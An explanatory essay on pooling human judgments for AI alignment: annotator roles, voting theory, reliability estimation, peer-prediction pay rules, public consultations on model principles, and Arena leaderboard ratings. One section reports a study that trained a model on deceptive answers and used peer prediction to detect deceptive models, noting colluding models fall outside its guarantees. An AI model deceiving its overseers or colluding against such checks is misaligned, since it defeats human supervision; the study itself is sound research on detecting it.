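A label can record what an annotator wants or what the annotator thinks is correct. If labels record what people want, it makes sense to give each view its share of a model's answers. But if 60% of annotators choose one answer to a question about a drug dose and 40% choose another, the split is evidence about which dose is right, and the model shouldn't give each dose in those proportions.

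### Three roles for an annotator

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the developer's own judgment to cases the developer has no time to decide. They can supply evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they can have authority, which means their choice counts because of who they are, as a legislator's vote does. Which role annotators have affects every stage of collecting labels.

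| Role | Whom to hire | What to ask | How to check labels | What to train on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developer would | Which response fits company policy? | Against the developer's own labels | Majority label |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Is this true, given what you know? | By agreement among annotators | Usually the majority label |
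| Evidence about a community | A representative sample | Would most people find this offensive? | Not by agreement | Share giving each answer |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the model be able to write this? | Not by agreement | Whatever is fair |

Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Coyne classes an early Anthropic project as evidence because its researchers let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and didn't filter the workers by agreement.

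Instructions rarely make the annotator's role clear. An annotator picking the more harmless response could apply company policy, a personal view or a guess about public opinion. Coyne suggests that this ambiguity partly explains why annotators often disagree, and recommends collecting labels separately for each quality. The developer could decide on tone, people with relevant knowledge could judge accuracy, and a representative sample could settle how the model handles political controversy. (Whether such a sample would have legitimate authority is a separate dispute.) The developer would still have to decide how much each quality counts.

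### When a majority is more reliable than one person

The case for pooling evidence goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If an odd number $n$ of people judge independently, and each is right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

This approaches 1 as $n$ grows if $p$ is above one half, and 0 if $p$ is below it. The theorem depends heavily on independence. Suppose a quarter of comparisons include a confidently worded wrong answer. Each annotator is right 30% of the time on those comparisons and 70% on the rest, which still averages 60%.

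| Annotators | Majority is right, independent errors | Majority is right, shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 71% |
| 101 | 98% | 75% |

When annotators share the same errors, no panel can do better than 75%, because adding people only makes the panel more likely to be wrong about the confident answers. Hiring annotators who make different mistakes would help more than hiring more who make the same ones.

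With three or more responses, the best way to combine judgments depends on how people make mistakes. In 1988 the economist Peyton Young analyzed Condorcet's assumption that everyone orders each pair correctly with the same probability $p$, independently of the other pairs. Under this assumption, the most probable true ranking is the Kemeny ranking, which contradicts the fewest pairwise judgments. However, the response most likely to be best can depend on $p$.

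Rankings from ten annotators with the 60/40 profile can be treated as evidence about which response is truly best. Six rank A (the full answer) over B (the answer with warnings) over C (the refusal), and four rank B over C over A. The result depends on $p$, the chance that an annotator orders any given pair correctly. If every true ranking is equally likely beforehand and $p$ is 0.6, A has a 61% chance of being the best response and B has 38%. If $p$ is 0.52, B is more likely to be best, at 42% to A's 39%. Young showed that the Borda count gives the best guess when people are barely better than chance.

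In 2005 Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm asked which voting rules pick the most likely winner under some model of independent errors. Every rule that gives points for ranks does, including the Borda count. The Copeland rule doesn't, because it can pick the same response from two separate sets of votes and a different one from the combined votes. Under independent errors, a response that is the most likely winner in each set must also be the most likely winner in the combined votes.

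### Estimating who is reliable

A majority vote counts careful and careless annotators equally. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating each person's reliability without knowing any correct answers. It works as follows:

1. Use the vote shares on each item as a first guess at the probability that each label is correct.
2. From those guesses, estimate how often annotator $j$ gives label $k$ when label $t$ is correct, written $C^{(j)}_{tk}$, and how common each correct label is, written $q_t$.
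3. Recalculate the probability that $t$ is correct for each item, where $y_j$ is annotator $j$'s label:

$$P(t \mid \text{labels}) = \frac{q_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,y_j}}{\sum_{s} q_s \prod_j C^{(j)}_{s,y_j}}.$$

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. If the two disagree with the first on a yes-or-no question, and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the first has an 80% chance of being right.

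Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, adapted this method to preference labels, which can be for the first response, the second or a tie. After estimating the annotators' reliability, they drop probable ties and give more weight in DPO training to pairs on which reliable annotators agree. At one setting, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88, and a pair that five equally reliable annotators split 3–2 gets 0.51.

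They tested the method on MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, it raised the win rate of a DPO-trained Llama 3 8B from 43.7% to 46.6%, but lowered that of Qwen2.5 7B from 78.2% to 77.1%. Most of their other comparisons showed gains. But an AI judge picked the winners, so the win rates don't show that the method recovered what people prefer. Part of the gain may also come from leaving out pairs that divided the annotators, since the method classed 29% of pairs as ties, compared with 12% under simple voting.

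Huang and colleagues assume that each pair of answers has a hidden true preference. They describe this assumption as a statistical device rather than a claim that one answer is objectively correct, but their calculation still treats dissent as unreliability.

### Separating error from real disagreement

Zhang and colleagues studied how far that assumption holds, using the individual labels behind two datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each pair of responses. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5. In 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators favored different responses and at least one had more than a slight preference. The public version of HelpSteer2 had left out the pairs with high disagreement.

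The researchers then read samples of the divided pairs and assigned causes, often more than one per pair. The table shows some of the most common causes.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Vague prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two different styles of refusal | 20% | 0% |

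This is good evidence that noise doesn't explain all the disagreement, but weaker evidence about how much of it is noise. The researchers inferred the causes from the text rather than asking the annotators, and they agreed only moderately with one another about them. An annotator who clicks at random leaves no sign in the responses, so this method would tend to undercount carelessness. Asking the same person the same question again later would measure carelessness more directly.

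Training on combined labels hides disagreement among annotators. One reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored responses 1.57 points apart on average when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 apart when most called a tie. When annotators strongly preferred opposite responses, the average gap was 1.34, closer to the gap for agreement than for a tie. Zhang and colleagues did better with models that learn from every label and predict a range of scores.

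Another approach is to model each annotator separately. Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced one such method, jury learning, in 2022. A model predicts how each annotator would label an item, and the developer chooses the makeup of the jury whose predicted labels decide the result. When practitioners chose juries to judge whether online comments were toxic, their choices changed 14% of the outcomes. Coyne classes jury learning as authority, because the developer decides whose labels count. The predictions are likely to be least accurate for people from groups with few labels in the data.

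*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) offers better data for studying who disagrees. Its 1,500 English-speaking participants include samples that match the UK and US censuses, and each rating is linked to a profile of the person who gave it. The researchers steered participants toward controversial topics and topics involving values. However, participants wrote their own prompts, so two people seldom rated the same responses. A difference between two groups' ratings may therefore reflect differences in their prompts as well as in their values.

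### Mistaking a value conflict for error, and the reverse

The Dawid–Skene method classifies the minority in the 60/40 profile as wrong. Suppose ten annotators judge many pairs, each containing a full answer and an answer with warnings, in random order. Six always choose the full answer and four always choose the one with warnings. The method starts with a 60% probability that the full answer is correct, so it estimates that each annotator in the majority is right 60% of the time and each in the minority 40%. In the next step, the probability that the full answer is correct rises to 98%, because the method now treats a minority annotator's choice as evidence for the other answer. After a few more rounds, the estimated accuracy is almost 100% for the majority and almost 0% for the minority.

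A method for screening users has a similar weakness. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose showing chatbot users two responses from models of different strength. If attentive people prefer the stronger model's response with probability $\mu$, a user with attentiveness $\eta$ chooses it with probability

$$\tfrac12 + \eta\,(\mu - \tfrac12).$$

A user who picks at random has an attentiveness of zero, but so does a careful user who prefers the weaker model's shorter answers half the time. The filter would discard both users' labels. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or accounting for their prompts when the models' win rates differ between users. That would help only if the groups captured the difference in taste.

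The opposite mistake is to treat errors as values and protect them. If some annotators miss a wrong dose because the answer is well written, proportional policies and methods that protect the worst-off group may both protect that error. To tell errors from values, developers need evidence beyond vote counts, such as expert checks, repeated questions or annotators' reasons.

### Why paying for agreement fails

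Annotators need a reason to look for the correct answer, even when one exists. Paying them for matching one another can reward them for misreporting their judgments, though developers may be tempted to do it because they often can't check the answers. Suppose 10% of responses are harmful and each annotator judges a response correctly 80% of the time. When an annotator judges a response harmful, there is still a 62% chance that a colleague will judge it safe, because harmful responses are rare. The annotator is therefore more likely to be paid for reporting that the response is safe. Annotators would also all receive full pay if they marked every response safe without reading it.

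Peer prediction is meant to correct this by paying people according to subtler relationships between their reports and other people's. In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) designed a version for comparisons. If an annotator says that response X is better than response Y, their payment depends on how two others compare X and Y with a third response, Z.

| | Second annotator prefers Z to Y | Second annotator prefers Y to Z |
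|---|---|---|
| **Third annotator prefers X to Z** | +2 | 0 |
| **Third annotator prefers Z to X** | 0 | −2 |

The signs reverse if the first annotator says that Y is better. If X really is better than Y, then Z should beat Y more often than it beats X. For example, if people prefer Z to Y 70% of the time and Z to X 40% of the time, choosing X earns 0.6 on average and choosing Y loses 0.6. If everyone answers at random or always picks the first response, the average payment is zero. Adding a constant avoids negative payments, but it has to be 2, not the 1 that the paper suggests.

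Chen and colleagues proved that honesty is each annotator's best choice if the others are honest. Universal honesty also pays annotators more than any other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy, except the one in which everyone reverses their answers, which pays the same. The proof assumes that annotators care only about money and are alike before they see the responses. It also assumes strong stochastic transitivity, which means that the better of two responses is more likely to be preferred over any third response.

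The 60/40 profile violates these assumptions, and honest members of the majority lose money under the formula as a result. Nobody prefers the refusal to B, but 40% prefer it to A. An annotator who honestly says that A is better than B therefore loses 0.8 on average, while one who lies gains 0.8. Chen and colleagues warn that the method may fail for polarized subjects such as politics.

They tested the formula on 249 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, choosing people with similar backgrounds to avoid large violations of transitivity. More than 75% of them would have earned a positive payment with their real rankings, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. A second test used 1,892 users of the music site Last.fm and a version of the formula that rewards agreement with a friend and penalizes agreement with a non-friend. On the question of whether they listened to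 Lady Gaga, real answers would have earned 0.37 on average, and random answers almost nothing. Both tests calculated payments on existing data, so nobody could respond to the incentive.

### Bonuses and rankings

Most such guarantees concern average payment, but employers often pay a bonus to workers who score above a cutoff. A dishonest strategy whose scores are lower on average but more variable might then pay better. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025), Zhang, Pennock and colleagues therefore look for rules under which honesty gives workers the best chance of reaching the cutoff, wherever it is set.

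Their enforced agreement rule fixes in advance how many times each of two labels may appear in a worker's answers, flips surplus labels at random, and then pays for agreement. In the example with harmful responses, without the rule, a worker who marks all 100 responses safe would match an honest colleague 74% of the time, while an honest worker would match 68% of the time. If the rule requires 26 "harmful" labels, the average number an honest worker would report, the lazy worker's rate falls to 62% and the honest worker's is about 67%. The guarantee covers only questions with two possible labels. In simulations based on real labels of chemical compounds, the rule got the same effort from workers at lower cost than the alternatives.

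Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) showed in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* that paying for simple agreement can work for rankings. Their rule pays for each pair that two annotators put in the same order and deducts for each pair that they order differently. If the responses are shuffled, "the first is better" is no more common than "the second is better", so annotators can't gain by choosing the more common label. Honesty then gives them the best chance of earning at least any given amount, provided that they all see noisy versions of one true order, even if some versions are noisier than others.

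The guarantee held in simulations with 25 annotators. On real sushi rankings, honest reports usually earned more than random ones, but not at every cutoff. When tastes conflict, the rule pays minorities to conform. In the 60/40 profile, a minority member earns 0.6 on average for an honest ranking and 1.4 for copying the majority's. The researchers also warn that people may coordinate on something easier to see than quality, which for AI responses could be length.

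### Training models with peer prediction

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, replaced the paid annotators with language models. One model's answer, $A_s$, earns a reward if it helps a separate "expert" model predict another model's answer, $A_t$:

$$\log P(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P(A_t).$$

If seeing the first answer raises the predicted probability of the second from 10% to 40%, the reward is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. The expert can be much weaker than the models it helps to score.

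The researchers first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Using DPO to train it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores then recovered most of the loss. The expert model had only 135 million parameters, yet its scores worked better than direct ratings from a judge with 7 billion. In separate tests of identifying deceptive models, AI judges did worse than guessing when the models were 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction worked even when the size difference was more than 100-fold.

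These questions had correct answers, and three of the four models that supplied answers for the training scores were not instructed to deceive. The main theorems don't cover models that collude. The results support using peer prediction to find facts, but they don't show that it can settle conflicts of value or that people would respond to it as the models did.

### Trials with paid people

No published field trial appears to have used these payment rules with people hired to compare AI responses. An earlier experiment with a different peer prediction rule gives some reason for caution. In 2014 Xi Alice Gao and colleagues had online participants play a repeated game for money. Under peer prediction, participants often coordinated on answers that revealed nothing about what they had seen. Most were truthful when their pay didn't depend on other people's reports. The bonus-penalty formula would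 make that kind of coordination worthless on average, but annotators would have to understand or learn this before it could change how they answer.

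## Public consultations on the principles a model should follow

A developer can ask people which rules a model should follow and then train the model to apply them, instead of having annotators compare responses. One rule can cover millions of conversations, and people can read and debate it more easily than a dataset of comparisons. But people who agree on a rule may still disagree about what it requires in a particular case.

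### Predicting how people would vote

Early projects asked people about specific cases and used software to infer their general views. The Moral Machine, a website that researchers at MIT launched in 2016, described a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and asked visitors which of two groups the car should spare. In 2018 Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues used about 18 million of these answers, from 1.3 million people, to build an automatic voting system. They described each outcome by features such as the number and ages of the people who would die, fitted weights for these features to each person's answers, and averaged the weights into one model of the population. For a new dilemma, the system predicts how the population would rank the outcomes and applies a voting rule to the predicted rankings.

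The averaged model treats differences between people as random variation that is the same for every outcome. Under that assumption, the Borda count, the Copeland rule and other common voting rules all pick the same outcome. The system therefore doesn't require a choice of voting rule, but only because averaging removes the disagreements that make the rules differ.

In WeBuildAI (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues built a separate model of each participant's priorities. Donors, volunteers, staff and recipients at a food charity in Pittsburgh compared possible deliveries, and software learned the models from their answers. For each new donation, the models rank the possible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings.

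### When majority views contradict each other

Voting on rules creates a problem that voting on answers doesn't. Suppose three people consider whether a model should refuse to explain the risky hobby. They agree that it should refuse only if two premises are true: the hobby is seriously dangerous, and models should refuse to explain seriously dangerous hobbies.

| | The hobby is seriously dangerous | Models should refuse to explain such hobbies | The model should refuse here |
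|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Eli | Yes | No | No |
| Fay | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that changing the size of the required majority doesn't solve it. For any group of two or more people judging two premises and their combination, no rule can do all of the following:

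- work for every set of consistent individual judgments
- always reach a consistent verdict that accepts either each claim or its negation
- treat all people alike
- decide every claim by the same test, based only on who accepts that claim.

The example is enough to prove this for three people. Under the last two conditions, only the number of people who accept a claim matters. Two people accept the first premise, two accept the second, and two deny the conclusion. If two votes are enough, the group contradicts itself. If two votes aren't enough, the group can't accept that the hobby is dangerous, so it must accept that it isn't, which only Fay believes. One vote is then enough, so the group must also accept Dana's view that the model should refuse, which requires the hobby to be dangerous.

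One option is to vote on the premises and derive the conclusion from them, which is roughly what happens when a developer trains a model on principles chosen by the public. Another is to vote only on the conclusion, as annotators do when they compare responses. In the example, voting on the premises produces a refusal that two of the three people oppose, while voting on the conclusion produces an answer that breaks a rule two of them support.

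A public vote on principles also leaves the model to judge the facts of each case. Halpern and colleagues add that someone must still use discretion when principles conflict, so the principles become something like voters whose judgments must be combined during training.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model judges responses using a set of written principles called a constitution. Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project collaborated on *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), in which members of the public supplied the principles.

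The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. They screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because such participants had caused data problems in a pilot. The sample therefore left out many people who have not used AI but may be affected by it.

Participants used Polis, an online platform where people submit short statements and vote on each other's, choosing agree, disagree or pass. The researchers wrote 21 statements to start the process, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement of their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. After the researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, 275 remained.

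To choose among these, the researchers used a measure called group-aware consensus. Polis grouped participants by their voting patterns and found two groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. The score of a statement $s$ is the product of the estimated shares of each group $g$ that agree with it:

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s) = \prod_g P(\text{agree} \mid g, s).$$

The researchers selected the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's constitution. This put the cutoff at 0.723. Suppose the two groups make up 65% and 35% of participants. If 98% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller one support a statement, it has 88% support overall, but it scores 0.69 and misses the cutoff. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74 and is included.

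*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) criticizes the process as a kind of majority rule. The selection rule is stricter than majority rule, because a majority can't adopt a statement that the smaller group largely rejects. But it protects only the minorities that the grouping detects. If 10% of participants object to a statement and everyone else agrees, the statement scores 0.71 and fails when the objectors all belong to the smaller group, but scores 0.81 and passes when they are spread evenly across both groups.

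The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". A language model used these instructions to choose between pairs of responses, and the model being trained learned from those choices and from human judgments of helpfulness. The researchers didn't give more weight to principles with more support, and left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

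The researchers trained a second model in the same way on Anthropic's constitution. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas, but the public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The models' scores on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics differed by less than half a percentage point. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

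The public model's answers to an opinion survey, however, matched those of every US political group slightly less well, by 2 to 3 points, probably because it declined to give opinions more often. Paid raters found no clear difference in helpfulness. The models' harmlessness ratings differed by 22 Elo points, which means one model would win about 53% of comparisons. The paper labels this scale as harmlessness in one place and harmfulness in another, so it's unclear which model did better.

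Only the constitutions differed, so the experiment is good evidence that principles from the public can change a model's behavior without reducing its abilities. It is weaker evidence that the model behaves as the public wanted, because Huang and colleagues did not measure how closely the model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that this question remained open. The participants also voted without seeing examples of model behavior.

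The high level of agreement calls for similar caution. For the median statement, the shares who agreed and disagreed were 75 percentage points apart, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign of common ground. They also acknowledge that people may agree on a general principle but not on how to apply it. Few people would vote against respectfulness, but voters might disagree about whether a blunt medical warning is respectful.

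### Having a language model write the options

Polis participants can vote only on statements that somebody has submitted. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, use a language model to write new statements that might attract more support. Their method produces a slate of statements that represents different views in proportion to the number of people who hold them. It relies on two kinds of query:

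- A **discriminative query** predicts how highly person $i$ would rate statement $\alpha$, written $u_i(\alpha)$.
- A **generative query** takes a group of people and a number $r$, and writes the statement that makes the $r$th-highest rating in the group as high as possible. With $r = 1$, the statement needs to please only one person. With $r$ equal to the size of the group, it has to be acceptable to everyone.

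To represent 100 people with five statements, the method works as follows:

1. Use a generative query with $r = 20$ to write a statement for the people who remain.
2. Add the statement to the slate and assign it to the 20 people with the highest predicted ratings for it.
3. Set those people aside and repeat until there are five statements.

If the queries work perfectly, the slate satisfies a version of justified representation. For any rating level $\theta$, if a group of 20 or more people all rate their assigned statements below $\theta$, then there is no possible statement, written or unwritten, that they would all rate at $\theta$ or above.

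Suppose such a group existed, and consider the first member whom the method set aside. The whole group was still available at the start of that round, so the method could have chosen the group's statement, which at least 20 people rate at $\theta$ or above. It must therefore have chosen a statement that did at least as well, and all 20 people assigned to that statement rate it at $\theta$ or above. The group member is one of those 20, which contradicts the assumption.

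A generative query needs information about everyone in the group, which may not fit into a single prompt. Fish and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, smaller queries either can't provide the guarantee or require an exponential number of attempts. If people's preferences have limited complexity, as measured by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, random samples are enough, and their size doesn't depend on the total number of people.

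The researchers used GPT-4o for the queries. Its predictions differed from people's ratings by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale, and it put pairs of ratings in the right order 87% of the time. It was worse at finding groups of people who might agree, so the researchers used standard clustering methods for that, asked GPT-4o to write statements for the groups, and kept the statement with the best predicted ratings.

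In August 2024 the researchers asked 100 US residents for their views on abortion and used the answers to generate five statements. Three supported abortion rights, one opposed them, and the fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of hardship. Another 100 people then rated these statements, along with five that GPT-4o had written from a single prompt containing all the original answers. For each set of five, the researchers matched 20 people to each statement to produce the highest average rating.

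| How well the assigned statement captured the person's view | Fish and colleagues' method | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| "Exceptionally" | 54 people | 50 people |
| "Excellently" | 30 people | 28 people |
| Less than "well" | 1 person | 3 people |
| Average rating, from 0 to 6 | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| Largest group that would do better with a statement from the other slate (20 would break the guarantee) | 5 people | 9 people |

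Although 84 people felt represented "excellently" or better, 78 did with the single prompt, so most of the success may come from the language model. Matching people to statements after they had given their ratings also raised both figures. The study shows that five statements can cover most people's views on a divisive subject, but not that people would accept the same policy, since the statements contradict one another. A developer would still have to choose between such statements or train a model for each.

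### Slates with a word limit

In *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia replaced the fixed number of statements with a limit on their total length, so a group's share of the words reflects its share of the population. If nine people in ten hold the same view, statements expressing it take up 90% of the words.

Their guarantee also allows for mistakes by the language model. Suppose predicted ratings can be wrong by one level, and each new statement gets at least 80% of the support that the best possible statement would get. The guarantee then protects only groups at least 25% larger than usual, and only against shortfalls of more than two rating levels. On a six-level scale, this weakens the guarantee considerably. Boehmer and colleagues proved that no method can avoid the part of this weakening that comes from rating errors.

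Their system, PROSE, needs only some text from each person, such as a product review or an online comment. They tested it on patients' reviews of drugs and on suggestions for improving the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky. The table compares its average score, on a scale from 1 to 6, with that of the best of four alternatives.

| Source of opinions | People | PROSE | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
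| Birth control reviews, all ratings equally common | 80 | 3.42 | 3.14 |
| Birth control reviews, mostly extreme ratings | 80 | 3.87 | 3.28 |
| Obesity drug reviews | 80 | 3.39 | 3.20 |
| Suggestions for Bowling Green | 41 | 3.54 | 3.06 |

GPT-4o produced these scores by estimating how well each person would feel represented. None of the reviewers or residents rated the statements. In the obesity test, a slate that GPT-4o wrote without reading any reviews scored 3.15, so GPT-4o may give higher scores to statements that merely sound plausible.

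### One statement for a whole group

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine produces one statement for a group instead of a slate. In the trial that Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues published in 2024, members of small groups in the UK each wrote an opinion on a social or political question. The system drafted several group statements and predicted how each member would rank them. It combined the predicted rankings using the Schulze method, a voting rule that picks the Condorcet winner if there is one. The members then criticized the winning draft, and the system revised it.

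Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views were closer together afterward. The advantage is modest, and the mediators were other participants rather than professionals. The trial is still stronger evidence than the PROSE tests, because the people whose opinions went into the statements also judged them.

The trial didn't test whether such statements would make good rules for an AI model. Sometimes a group agrees on a statement because the statement leaves out the point in dispute. That may be useful in a political discussion, but the statement wouldn't specify how a model trained on it should respond when the disputed point comes up.

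### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to work out rules from a survey of people's judgments of responses. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States, and all could read English. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four responses to each and explained the ranking.

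OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is limited evidence of public support for the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the reasoning model's earlier training used data on human preferences, so its judgments may have matched those of participants for reasons unrelated to the Spec. The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how often participants agreed with one another.

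OpenAI looked for rule changes in two ways. In one, a reasoning model proposed changes and kept those that brought the Spec's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher studied the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The participants did not judge the proposals. This is a serious gap because people can favor the same response for incompatible reasons. In the hobby example, Eli and Fay both oppose a refusal, but each accepts the premise that the other rejects.

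*Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by the AI vendor OwnYourAI, describes one of the changes OpenAI adopted. The new wording allows political content for a broad audience on any topic, including a particular politician or party, as long as it doesn't exploit people's individual or demographic characteristics to manipulate them.

OpenAI did not adopt two other proposals that had considerable support. Many participants wanted models to produce political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI was concerned about large-scale political targeting. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI put off until it had done more work on safeguards. Both decisions are reasonable, since participants judged prompts one at a time and had little chance to consider wider effects, but they show that OpenAI treated the survey as advice.

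### Who sets the options and who decides

The people who run a consultation influence its result before anyone votes. OpenAI chose the prompts and generated the responses, so participants had little chance to raise subjects it had left out. Polis participants could write their own statements, but Huang and colleagues removed some, including "The AI should report illegal activity", because the model could not do so. Many current models can send messages and use other software, so the same proposal would now be a real policy question.

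When a language model writes the options, its biases can affect them too, and participants may try to manipulate it through what they write. For important decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest having participants vote on the generated slate alongside statements written by other participants. The organizers would reject the slate if one of those statements showed that it failed to represent a large enough group.

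None of these procedures obliges a company to adopt the result. In February 2025 OpenAI wrote that it wanted to consider much broader public input in future versions of the Spec. Later that year, in its report on the survey, it said it was less likely to adopt public proposals for rules with greater authority over the model. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), many changes since the first version have come from public feedback, but staff from several departments approve the final text.

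In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and human agency, as announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company says that it writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, and that developers and users direct the models within them.

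Anthropic's consultation had a small effect on a released model. The 2024 model card for Claude 3 reported that the company had added a principle from the project encouraging respect for disability rights. When Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, it described feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models, not a public vote.

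## Votes from deployed systems, in leaderboards and user feedback

Users of AI systems judge responses to prompts they wrote for their own purposes, and they do so in far greater numbers than the people who answer organizers' questions in a consultation. Developers and researchers use these votes to rank models and sometimes to train them.

### An election with models as candidates

The best-known ranking comes from Arena, a website that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley launched in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later renamed LMArena. A visitor enters a prompt, reads responses from two anonymous models and votes for one. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site then reveals the models' names, and only votes cast before the reveal are counted. On November 22, 2026, Arena's text leaderboard ranked 427 models using 9.2 million votes (Arena, 2026).

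The models are the candidates in this election, and each ballot compares two of them. Arena fits a Bradley–Terry rating $\theta$ for each model by maximizing

$$\sum_t \frac{1}{P(x_t,y_t)}\,\log\sigma\big(\theta_{x_t}-\theta_{y_t}\big),$$

where $x_t$ is the winner of vote $t$, $y_t$ is the loser, and $P$ is the probability that the site pairs those two models. Dividing by $P$ makes up for showing some pairs more often than others. On the published scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. In November the top model, Gemini 4 Carbon, had 1,527 points and the next, Gemini 4 Argon, had 1,520, which implies that Carbon would win 51% of votes between them.

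Developers use the same loss to train reward models, where it compares responses instead of models. With enough votes on every pair, it therefore ranks models by Borda count, as Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) note in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*. This means the top-ranked model does not necessarily beat the runner-up in direct votes between the two.

Unlike an ordinary election, Arena lets people vote as often as they like, so frequent visitors have more influence. Each vote also concerns a different prompt, so winning 60% of votes doesn't mean that 60% of users prefer the model. The same is true of a 60% win rate from an AI judge.

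### Style, position and near-identical models

Votes respond to presentation as well as content. In a 2024 analysis, *Does Style Matter?*, the leaderboard's organizers added differences in length, headings, bold text and lists to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(x \text{ beats } y) = \sigma\big(\theta_x - \theta_y + \gamma\cdot z\big).$$

Here $z$ lists the style differences between the two responses, and $\gamma$ measures how much each one influences voters. Length had by far the largest effect. With the correction, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Arena still uses this kind of correction, which amounts to deciding which preferences count. The votes don't show whether people choose longer answers because they contain more useful information, in which case the correction discards a real preference, or because length merely impresses them, in which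 case it removes a mistake.

Other biases are easier to classify as errors. In 2026 Arena began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons partway through. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that voters in these comparisons favored the response on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena now estimates both effects and removes them from the ratings.

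Near-identical models distort leaderboard ratings, just as copied responses distort the Borda count. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, give an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. Ratings fitted with one copy of each model predict that A beats C 78% of the time. With ten copies of B, the prediction falls to 63%, because the many close contests with B outweigh the lopsided one between A and C.

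Arena's list contains many related models. In November, versions of Anthropic's Claude held ranks 5 to 10, within 6 points of one another. Suppose a rival beats six such versions 10 percentage points more often than the ratings predict. If every pair counts equally, this raises the rival's rating by roughly 1 point when it has also faced 400 other models, and by roughly 6 points when it has faced only 60 others. A 6-point gain is close to the gap between first and second place.

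### Private testing and unequal sampling

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million votes on 243 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They found that companies could test many unreleased versions of a model on the site and publish only the best score. Meta had 27 private versions there shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10.

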